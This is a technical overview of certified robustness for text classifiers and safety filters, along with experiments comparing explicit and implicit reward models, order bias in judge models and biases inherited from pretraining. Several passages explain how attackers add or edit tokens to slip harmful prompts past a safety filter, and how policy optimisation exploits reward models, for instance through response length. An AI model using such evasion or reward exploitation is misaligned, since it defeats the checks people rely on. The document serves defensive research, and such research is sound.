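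The results were better on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The researchers also attacked the classifier with a search method called Charmer and tried every possible single edit.

| AG-News | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 74.80% | | |
| Accuracy under the Charmer attack | | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Accuracy after trying every edit | | 62.07% | too slow to compute |
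| Accuracy verified by LipsLev | | 38.80% | 13.93% |

In the exhaustive test, the classifier was robust to any one edit on 62.07% of the articles, and LipsLev verified fewer than two-thirds of those. So much of the shortfall comes from the cautious bound rather than a fragile classifier. The exhaustive test doesn't depend on the formula for G, so the doubt about insertions doesn't affect the 62.07% figure. No exhaustive test supports the 13.93% figure for two edits.

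LipsLev's advantage over testing every single-character variant of an article is speed. One article can have up to 85,686 variants, and testing them all took 29 seconds on average, while LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds. Longer texts were easier to verify, perhaps because one character matters less in them. Verified articles averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228.

The same reasoning would apply to a reward model with a known constant G. If one response scores m higher than another, k edits to one of them can't change the ranking as long as kG is less than m. If an attacker can make k edits to each response, or to a prompt that affects both scores, the guarantee requires 2kG to be less than m.

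But LipsLev doesn't cover the models that developers use. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so G can't be computed without changing the attention layers or limiting the bound to a neighbourhood of each input. Tokenisers add another difficulty, because changing one character can split a word into different tokens and alter several inputs at once. Some earlier methods can certify transformers against replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list. Methods based on random sampling can also cover insertions and deletions, but their guarantees hold only with high probability.

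### Checking shortened prompts

Erase-and-check (Kumar et al., 2023) gives a safety filter a provable robustness guarantee without changing its architecture. It runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose a filter flags a certain harmful prompt, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. If the filter also checks the prompt with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to the last 20, one of these versions will be the original prompt, which it flags. This guarantee depends only on the filter flagging the original, so it holds for a transformer of any size. If the filter catches 90% of harmful prompts in their original form, checking the shortened versions catches at least 90% of them after the attack.

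The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt that arrives with 100 tokens:

| Where the added tokens can be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |

More checks also produce more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, it would block about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and about 84% with 1,811. The real increase would probably be smaller because versions of the same prompt resemble one another. But erasing words can create a harmful text that the user never wrote. For example, erasing the first word of "Never mix bleach and ammonia" turns a warning into a dangerous instruction.

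The guarantee covers only tokens added to a harmful prompt. If the attacker instead replaces one of the prompt's own tokens, erasing the replacement doesn't restore the original, and the filter may not recognise what remains as harmful. The guarantee also doesn't protect harmless prompts, which an attacker could alter so that the filter blocks them.

### When a large change isn't a change

So far, a small change has meant a change to few pixels or characters, but this is the wrong measure for some tasks. Rotating a molecule changes all its coordinates but leaves it the same molecule. The forces on its atoms should rotate with it, so a model that predicted the same forces as before would be wrong. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) therefore defines robustness so that inputs count as the same if they differ only by a symmetry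 of the task.

They measure the distance between two inputs after aligning them as well as the symmetry allows:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g of d(x, g·x′)

Here d is an ordinary distance and g ranges over the symmetry's transformations. For example, the absolute differences between the signal (0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a shifted copy with a small error, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1.1, 0), add up to 6.1. If circular shifts are a symmetry of the task, the copy can be moved back three places, which reduces the distance to 0.1.

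The output needs a similar correction. A prediction f(x) is robust if, for every x′ within a distance ε of x and every transformation g,

d_out(f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′)) ≤ δ

where d_out measures the difference between two predictions. In words, we change the input slightly, transform it, make a prediction and undo the transformation. The result must then be within δ of the original prediction.

Checking this for every transformation could be very difficult. But if the model is equivariant to the same transformations, then f(g·x′) = g·f(x′), and undoing the transformation gives f(x′). The condition then reduces to ordinary robustness, so an ordinary certificate for one input also covers all its transformed copies, which would need further proof in a model without the symmetry. Equivariance doesn't make the ordinary certificate easier to obtain or its radius larger.

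Schuchardt and colleagues obtain the ordinary certificates with randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the predictions. The noise and the way the predictions are combined must also respect the symmetry. For small errors in atoms' positions, the guaranteed limit on the change in predicted forces was on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's test error. These guarantees hold with high probability rather than with certainty, because the method estimates the effect of the noise from samples.

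Comparing two answers has this kind of symmetry, since swapping the answers should reverse the preference. A reward model that scores each answer separately has it automatically, because r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) changes sign when the answers are swapped. A certificate for one order therefore also holds for the other.

### Paraphrases and other changes outside the set

Paraphrase doesn't fit this definition, because no fixed operation rewords every sentence and preserves its meaning. Guarantees based on edit distance don't cover it either, because a paraphrase can require too many edits. "What is the way to open a lock without its key?" is 26 characters longer than "How do I pick a lock?", so at least 26 edits separate the two questions. LipsLev's verified accuracy on AG-News was only 13.93% at two edits. Erase-and-check doesn't cover this paraphrase because the original question isn't among its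 shortened versions. This gap matters because audits have found reward models that change their ranking when someone rewords a response.

Even a short edit distance can also include edits that change a text's meaning. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", and a certificate with a radius of 1 would guarantee that the classifier gives both the same label. This does no harm when sorting news by topic, but the output of a safety classifier or reward model sometimes has to change when a single letter does.

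Patch certificates have similar gaps. PatchGuard's main results assume a single square patch no larger than a stated size, and do not cover faint changes spread over the whole image. Caro and colleagues found that small filters seem to make networks more sensitive to some of these faint changes, so a design that resists patches could be easier to fool with them.

These guarantees suit safety classifiers better than reward models. An attacker who disguises a forbidden picture or prompt often wants to keep most of it intact, and a certificate can cover some disguises of this kind. A language model trained against a reward model has no such restriction and can move to entirely different responses, far outside the certified radius of anything in the training data. A certificate that a score is stable under small edits also doesn't show that the score was right.

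## Experiments on two ways of computing a reward

None of the certificates covers paraphrases, but researchers can measure how often a reward model ranks paraphrased responses correctly. Razin and colleagues did this for two designs that started from the same language models, were trained on the same preference pairs with the same loss, and differed only in the last step, in which the network turns a response into a score. One design was much worse at recognising a familiar answer in new words, but better at judging some unfamiliar subjects.

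### Two scores from one language model

The explicit score of a response y to a prompt x is the weighted sum r(x,y) = ⟨u,h⟩ from the first section. The implicit score is

r(x,y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model (usually a copy from before training), and β is a positive constant. If training triples a response's probability, its implicit score rises from 0 to β ln 3, or about 1.1β. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit score is a sum with one term per token.

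Implicit reward models are a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found the implicit kind consistently worse. Razin and colleagues found exceptions in code and reasoning tasks, which Lin, Seto and colleagues had left for future work.

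Explicit and implicit reward models use the same transformer up to the hidden representation. The explicit model then applies one list of weights to every response, while the implicit model uses a language model's output layer, which has a separate list for each token in the vocabulary. With 4,096 numbers in the representation and 100,000 tokens, the explicit model's last layer has 4,096 weights and the implicit model's has about 410 million. The difference resembles that between convolutional and locally connected networks. The explicit model's last layer applies what it learns from one wording to all others, whereas the implicit model's last layer has to learn about each token separately.

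### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes the score of some other response. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit model, the change is

ηg·⟨h̄, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

where h̄, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the other, preferred and rejected responses, and η is the learning rate. The factor g = σ(r(x,y⁻) − r(x,y⁺)) is close to 1 when the model ranks the training pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The other response's score rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Its words matter only through the representation.

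For an implicit model, the change depends on every pairing of a token in the other response with a token in a training response. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − p − q + s

Here p is the probability of the new token in the training context, q is the probability of the training token in the new context, and s measures how much the model's predictions in the two contexts overlap. Pairings with the preferred response are added and those with the rejected response are subtracted. When two different tokens could easily replace each other, p and q are large and ρ tends to be negative.

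Suppose a model can answer a question with one of four words, and we train it to prefer "yes" to "no". The table shows the effect of one small training step. The explicit model's representations are made up. Each column of changes has its own unit.

| Response | Probability before | Change in implicit score | Representation | Change in explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred) | 40% | +0.7 | (1, 0) | +1.0 |
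| sure | 40% | −0.3 | (0.9, 0.1) | +0.8 |
| no (rejected) | 10% | −1.3 | (0, 1) | −1.0 |
| nope | 10% | −0.3 | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8 |

ρ is −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.34 = −0.46 when "sure" is paired with "yes" and −0.4 − 0.1 + 0.34 = −0.16 when it is paired with "no", a difference of −0.3. The probabilities must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely takes probability away from "sure", even though they mean the same thing. The implicit scores of "sure" and "nope" fall by the same amount, so training doesn't change how the implicit model ranks them. Training the explicit model raises the score of "sure" and lowers that of "nope" because their representations resemble those of "yes" and "no", respectively.

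If the representations also change during training, the formulas gain extra terms that depend on the network. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments, and the results still mostly fitted the simpler analysis.

### A theorem about unseen words

The example contains the main idea of a theorem by Razin and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the representations are fixed, every response is a single token, and both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. Both are trained by gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the implicit model's reference is its own starting point. The test responses are tokens that never appeared as responses in training.

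Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 0.5. Training adjusts output weights only for tokens that appeared as responses. The scores of two unseen tokens start equal and stay equal, so every test pair is a tie.

The explicit model's weights converge in direction to the separator u*, the shortest weight vector satisfying ⟨u*, h⁺ − h⁻⟩ ≥ 1 for every training pair. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that u* ranks correctly. These could be all of the test pairs or none, depending on the representations. If "nope" had a representation similar to that of "yes", the explicit model would choose wrongly with high confidence.

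Real responses have many tokens and share most of them with the training responses, so we can't tell from the theorem how large the difference will be in practice. The implicit model's failure also concerns new responses, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to unseen prompts if the possible responses stay the same.

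### Agreement in other words

To test the prediction on longer responses, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement on 80 prompts, then tested them on 40 others. They also tested paraphrases of these responses, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The results are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three training runs each.

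| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | training | 1 | 1 |
| Original | test | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | test | 1 | 0.019 |

The implicit models' accuracy of 0.019 is far worse than guessing. They had learned to prefer agreement but almost always preferred the paraphrased disagreement. The coefficients suggest that this happened because making "yes" more likely after "the answer is" makes "certainly" less likely after a similar phrase, and making "no" less likely leaves more probability for other ways of disagreeing.

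The explicit models succeeded because the original language models already represented agreement and disagreement differently. Before any reward training, the separator u* ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others.

The test is narrow, however. Each side had only two paraphrases, so there were at most four different pairs of paraphrased responses across all the prompts. The right choice was also the same for every prompt, which is rarely true of real preference data.

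### Chat, mathematics and code

A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to math problems. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses, reusing as few of the original words as possible, and also translate the responses into French and Spanish. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and judged 39 valid. Other test pairs came from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

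| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| | paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| | in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| | in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| | *average of the three reworded sets* | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| | RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| | RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| | *average of the three sets on other subjects* | 0.621 | 0.720 |
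| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| | RewardBench code | 0.604 | 0.740 |
| | UltraFeedback, average of four versions | 0.481 | 0.461 |

With chat training, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit models on both the original and the reworded responses. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit models, so the gap hardly changed. The implicit models lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, and the explicit models lost about a quarter. Razin and colleagues argue that the gap on the original test set has the same cause as the gap on reworded responses, since the original responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but the figures would look similar if explicit models simply learned more from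 2,000 pairs.

The evidence from mathematics training is much clearer. Both kinds of model ranked about 97% of the RewardMATH test pairs correctly, but on the RewardBench mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. The implicit models had scored 73.7% on the same RewardBench pairs after training on chat, so training on mathematics made them worse at judging these pairs than training on chat did. The explicit models did slightly better on RewardBench than on their own test set, so the two answers in each RewardBench pair may differ in some easily recognised way, perhaps in style, that the explicit models had learned to use.

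On unfamiliar subjects, the explicit models' advantage often reversed. After chat training, the implicit models were 22 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench mathematics and 8 points more accurate on code. They also did better on code after mathematics training. Razin and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and their theory predicts only that explicit models should have no particular advantage there. A developer who expects a policy to handle new subjects therefore can't assume that an explicit model will be more reliable.

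The explicit models also gave larger margins between scores, which can help reinforcement learning because nearly equal scores provide little to learn from. Relative to the spread of each model's scores, the average gap between two UltraFeedback responses was 1.01 for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit ones. But a large margin does not mean that the ranking is right. When the chat-trained explicit models judged RewardBench mathematics, the average gap was 1.09, although they were hardly better than guessing.

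These paraphrases, like the edits in reWordBench, weren't aimed at any particular reward model, so the tests don't measure resistance to an adversary. An optimiser would search for text whose representation gives a high score regardless of what the text means, and the explicit formula doesn't prevent it from finding such text.

### Three rival explanations

Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because their task is harder to learn. An implicit model raises a response's score by raising its probability, so it seems that the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in large networks.

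The researchers trained implicit and explicit reward models on 1,000 graphs of 10 points, each with a correct and an incorrect route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit models chose the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit models 98.0%. When the researchers asked the implicit models to write a route for each graph, none of the routes were correct.

This is possible because an implicit model can provably score every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one while raising the total probability of the correct responses by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is at most about 2.7. A model that initially writes a correct route once in a trillion attempts could then rank all routes perfectly and still write a correct one fewer than three times in a trillion. So implicit models can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to generate them,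 though results from one artificial task aren't enough to conclude that the difficulty of generating never matters.

Two other differences might explain the gap. An explicit model normally uses only the representation at the end of the response, and an implicit model subtracts the reference model's log probability. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model that averaged the representations of all the response's tokens and an implicit model without a reference model. The pattern stayed the same, although they tried this with only one language model.

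The experiments also included reward models that answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After chat training, these models scored 0.714 on the original test set, 0.666 on the reworded sets and 0.616 on the other subjects, much like the explicit models. The advantage on reworded responses therefore seems to come from judging the response as a whole instead of adding up the probabilities of its words, and it doesn't require a special linear layer.

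### Larger models and half-finished responses

Independent results also show the gap on ordinary test pairs. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained explicit and implicit models on about 90% of an 80,000-pair dataset and tested them on the rest. The explicit model was more accurate for all seven base models. In the Qwen3 family, the gap grew steadily with model size, from 5.7 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters (83.9% against 78.2%) to 10.9 at 32 billion (93.5% against 82.6%). The gap is therefore not limited to small models or small training sets. But Nikulkov used the implicit models only as a baseline for another method and didn't test paraphrases.

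The ranking reversed when the models saw only the first half of each response. The implicit models were right 74% to 80% of the time and the ordinary explicit models only 48% to 60%. An implicit score is a sum over tokens, so it can be computed up to any token. Ordinary training of an explicit model uses only the score at the last token and leaves the scores at earlier tokens meaningless.

Nikulkov corrected this without changing the architecture, by adding two penalties to the loss. One pushes the score at each token towards the final score, and the other pushes it towards the score at the next token. At 32 billion parameters, the explicit model trained this way ranked 88.9% of pairs of half-finished responses correctly and kept its accuracy on complete ones. But with the two smallest base models, implicit models were still better at judging half-finished responses.

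Process reward models judge each step of a solution, so they need to score partial responses. Implicit versions are attractive because they can learn from whether the final answer is correct, without labels for the steps. But Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that this training determines only the total of the step scores. If a three-step solution should score 3 in total, step scores of 1, 1 and 1 fit as well as 5, −1 and −1, and the second set would wrongly penalise two good steps. They expected such scores to be especially unreliable when solutions were formatted differently from the training data.

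In one experiment, researchers kept the log-probability ratio but divided it by the number of tokens so far and trained it at every point in the solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, this raised the F1 score (which combines two kinds of accuracy) of a small Qwen3 model to 39.1, compared with 27.8 and 25.4 for two standard implicit models. So at least some of the weakness of implicit step scores comes from their training rather than the formula. The experiment doesn't show whether the same change would help with paraphrases.

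### Values that come from pretraining

An explicit model can recognise "certainly" as agreement because pretraining has already placed it near "yes". Relying on pretraining can also bring in preferences that nobody expressed in the comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the possible answers by the scores the models gave them.

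They grouped the answers with a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

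The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words, even before instruction tuning. They then applied the implicit formula to Llama as if it were a version of Gemma trained on preferences, and used the ratio of the two models' probabilities to infer what those preferences would have been. A plain log ratio gives too much weight to words that neither model would use. A nonsense token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ scores 6.9, while "Freedom" rising from 0.2 to 0.6 scores only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the word's average probability in the two models, which reduces the nonsense token's score to almost zero and gives "Freedom" 0.44. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

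Released reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models, so the researchers also trained their own on identical data with identical settings, starting from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during about the first third of training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset to mitigate it. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and their gap from the Llama-based ones remained even with the most data tested.

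One released pair of models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text. This may also preserve its preferences, but nobody has tested that separately. Christian and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Murthy and others, who found that differences between base models narrowed during training but did not disappear.

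A reward model is supposed to reflect the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, but part of its ranking here came from the choice of base model. These rankings differ from a preference for a wrong solution, because there is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The base models all use transformers, so their pretraining is a more likely cause than their architecture. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers to variations of two questions, and it is unclear how strongly the bias affects the scores of ordinary long responses. Safety classifiers that use hidden representations could inherit biases in the same way.

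Implicit reward models might inherit less of this bias. They subtract the reference model's log probability, so before training they give "Freedom" and "Love" the same score, whichever language model they start from. But training changes the scores through the same pretrained representations, so the bias could return. Christian and colleagues didn't train any implicit models on preference pairs to check.

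## Experiments on answer order and other symmetries of judgement

Explicit and implicit reward models score each response separately with the same weights, so the order of two responses can't affect which one wins. Many developers instead ask a language model to read both responses in one prompt and choose the better one. The order can affect this judge's choice because it has no built-in symmetry, and researchers have tried to add that symmetry.

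### Swapping two responses

Suppose a reward model gives one response a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability p that the first is better is σ(1.2 − 0.4), or about 0.69. If we swap the responses, the scores swap too, and the probability becomes σ(0.4 − 1.2), or about 0.31. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), swapping turns p into 1 − p. This holds for any model weights, and for responses unlike anything in the training data.

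A judge model could learn this symmetry, but nothing guarantees that it will. In most language models, tokens in the second response can draw on the first response, but not vice versa. The model also receives information about each token's position. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), developers often shuffle the responses during training, but the resulting models are still highly asymmetric.

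### Order effects in judge models

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three language models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed which answer the model judged better for 76.2% of pairs with Llama3-8B, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 25.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The size and direction of the bias vary. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted order-dependent verdicts on pairs of summaries and found 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of its 908 cases, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but it suggests that a correction measured on one task may not work on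 another.

One such correction adds a term for display order to the Bradley-Terry model, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) traces to the 1970s. The probability that the first response wins becomes σ(r₁ − r₂ + b), where b measures the advantage of coming first. With b = 0.5, a response whose reward is higher by 0.2 will probably lose if it comes second, while one whose reward is higher by 2 will probably win in either position. This fits the observation in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position matters most when the responses are close in quality.

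### Removing position from attention

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace order effects to the restriction to earlier tokens and the information about position. Their method, PINE, changes both without retraining the model:

1. Tokens in each response can draw on the whole of the other response. Within a response, they still draw only on earlier tokens, so word order keeps its meaning.
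2. While processing one response, the network numbers the positions as if that response came last.
3. The tokens after the responses, including the verdict, need the two responses in some order. PINE measures how strongly each of these tokens attends to each response when position information is left out, and adjusts for the response's length. It then places the response with the higher score nearer.
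4. The network repeats this in every layer and every attention head.

The proof goes layer by layer. The initial representation of a token doesn't depend on where its response appears. If the input to a layer doesn't depend on the order of the responses, then neither do the attention scores, the new position numbers or the layer's output. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on the order either. The theorem covers moving a response together with its label, so the model could still prefer whichever response has the label "A".

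Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench with nine language models. Compared with ordinary judging in random order, accuracy on the full benchmark rose for eight models, by 0.6 to 5.1 percentage points, and fell by about one point for the ninth. On the reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code, accuracy rose for all nine, by 0.8 to 11.7 points. The table shows five of the models.

| Reasoning pairs | Correct response first | Correct response second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
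|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

The random-order figures look too low. Accuracy in random order should be close to the average of the two fixed orders, but for four of the nine models it is lower than in both. Compared with that average, PINE still improves reasoning accuracy for eight models, though only barely for Llama-3 8B, and lowers it by nearly 7 points for Qwen1.5 72B. PINE also made some models slightly worse at following instructions. They sometimes answered the user's question instead of comparing the responses.

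### Averaging over both orders

A simpler method is to run the judge once in each order and average the results. If a response wins with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its average is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.4, whichever order we start with. The symmetry is exact, and the method works even for models available only through an online service. But if the judge gives only a verdict and picks the first response both times, the result is a tie.

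Averaging requires two runs, and PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging, so the two methods take similar amounts of time. On the reasoning pairs, Wang and colleagues report 73.4% for PINE and 69.0% for averaging with Llama-3 8B. With Qwen1.5 7B, the figures were 63.0% for PINE and 58.2% for averaging. On the full benchmark, PINE led by only 0.8 points with Llama-3 8B and 0.2 points with Qwen1.5 7B. Averaging over every order soon becomes impractical with more texts to compare, since five responses have 120 orders. PINE needs only one run, although with 20 documents in a question-answering task it took about eight times as long as ordinary inference.

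PINE's symmetry can fail in practice. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found in *RoToR* that low-precision arithmetic often gives several texts the same attention score, and the texts' original order may then determine which goes first. With 30 texts, 42.3% of the scores were tied. Ties should be rarer when a judge compares only two responses. The paper's own method sorts the texts once, for example alphabetically, and was 43% faster than PINE in the same test. It was tested on question answering, not on judging.

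Even without ties, rounding can break a symmetry that is exact on paper, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such design, which changes the attention and position information, raised a model's invariance score from 49.33% to 93.33%, but some predictions still changed with the order. *Set-LLM* (2025) also changes both, but then trains the model with these changes, and reports no additional running time.

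### What direct comparison adds

Scoring each answer separately avoids order effects, but the network can't compare the answers' details directly. If two long proofs differ in one line, a judge that reads both can compare the two versions of that line, while a reward model has to detect the error without the other proof as a reference.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds of judge on the same 22,000 preference pairs. Each judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 0 to 10. The table averages the pairwise judges' accuracy over both answer orders and counts a tie between separately scored answers as half correct.

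| Test and model size | Pairwise accuracy | Verdicts that changed with order | Separate-scoring accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B | 58.8% | 36.8% | 58.5% | 9.4% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | 72.6% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 13.7% |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 57.3% | 27.7% | 61.7% | 8.0% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 70.8% | 20.6% | 68.3% | 16.6% |

On this measure, neither design is consistently better. Whitehouse and colleagues use a stricter measure, which counts a pairwise verdict as correct only if it is correct in both orders and gives no credit for ties. On the stricter measure, separate scoring does better in three of the four rows and equally well in the fourth. Rewarding the 8B pairwise judge only when it was correct in both orders reduced the share of verdicts that changed with answer order on PPE Correctness from 36.8% to 28.7%, still far from the exact symmetry of separate scoring.

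Direct comparison also takes more computation. Ranking 100 responses by comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900 runs, while scoring each response separately takes 100. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise judges are also more easily influenced by superficial features such as length and tone. But separate scoring can still be affected by order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that if the prompt contains a marking scheme, the order of its criteria or possible scores can change the result.

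### Preferences that go in a circle

A single score per response also can't represent cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles can arise even if every annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a general preference model that can represent cycles and keeps the swap symmetry. It processes each response separately but gives it a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the model compares responses i and j with

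s(i,j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

The probability p that i wins is σ(s(i,j)). Swapping i and j changes the sign of s, so p again becomes 1 − p. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to aᵢ − aⱼ, the ordinary difference between two scores. But if A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), then s(A,B), s(B,C) and s(C,A) are all about 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. The full model uses several such pairs of numbers and weights them according to the prompt.

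This model was 100% accurate on four datasets that Zhang and colleagues built from three-way cycles, while ordinary reward models scored 50% to 63%. A single score can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so this result mainly confirms the mathematics. On RewardBench, the best version raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench tests each pair separately, so the improvement doesn't show that real preferences are cyclic.

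In all 12 comparisons, language models trained against the general preference model had a higher win rate against GPT-4-turbo than those trained against an ordinary reward model. But their responses were usually longer, and after a correction for length, their win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. In one case, the responses averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 with the ordinary reward model. Swap symmetry evidently doesn't prevent optimisation from exploiting a preference for length.

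Cycles also change what training should aim for, because there may be no best response. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this model and describes the comparisons as a two-player game, like rock-paper-scissors. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also extends the approach.

### Building in moral symmetries

A more speculative proposal is to build moral symmetries into networks. If a model judges that Alice was wrong to embezzle money, it should give the same verdict when the story is about Ahmed. For a reward model, this means

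r(g·x, g·y) = r(x,y)

where g replaces the names consistently in the prompt x and the response y. The hope is that such a model would need less feedback, because a correction about one person would apply to everyone.

Exchanging two names is a fixed, reversible operation, so it fits the mathematics of symmetry better than paraphrasing does. A developer could enforce this symmetry without a new architecture by replacing every name with a neutral label before scoring. But this also removes information the model may need. A model that reads "Person 1 won two Nobel Prizes" can't check whether the claim is true. Broader moral principles are harder to enforce as symmetries, because it is unclear which operation the network should be symmetric under.

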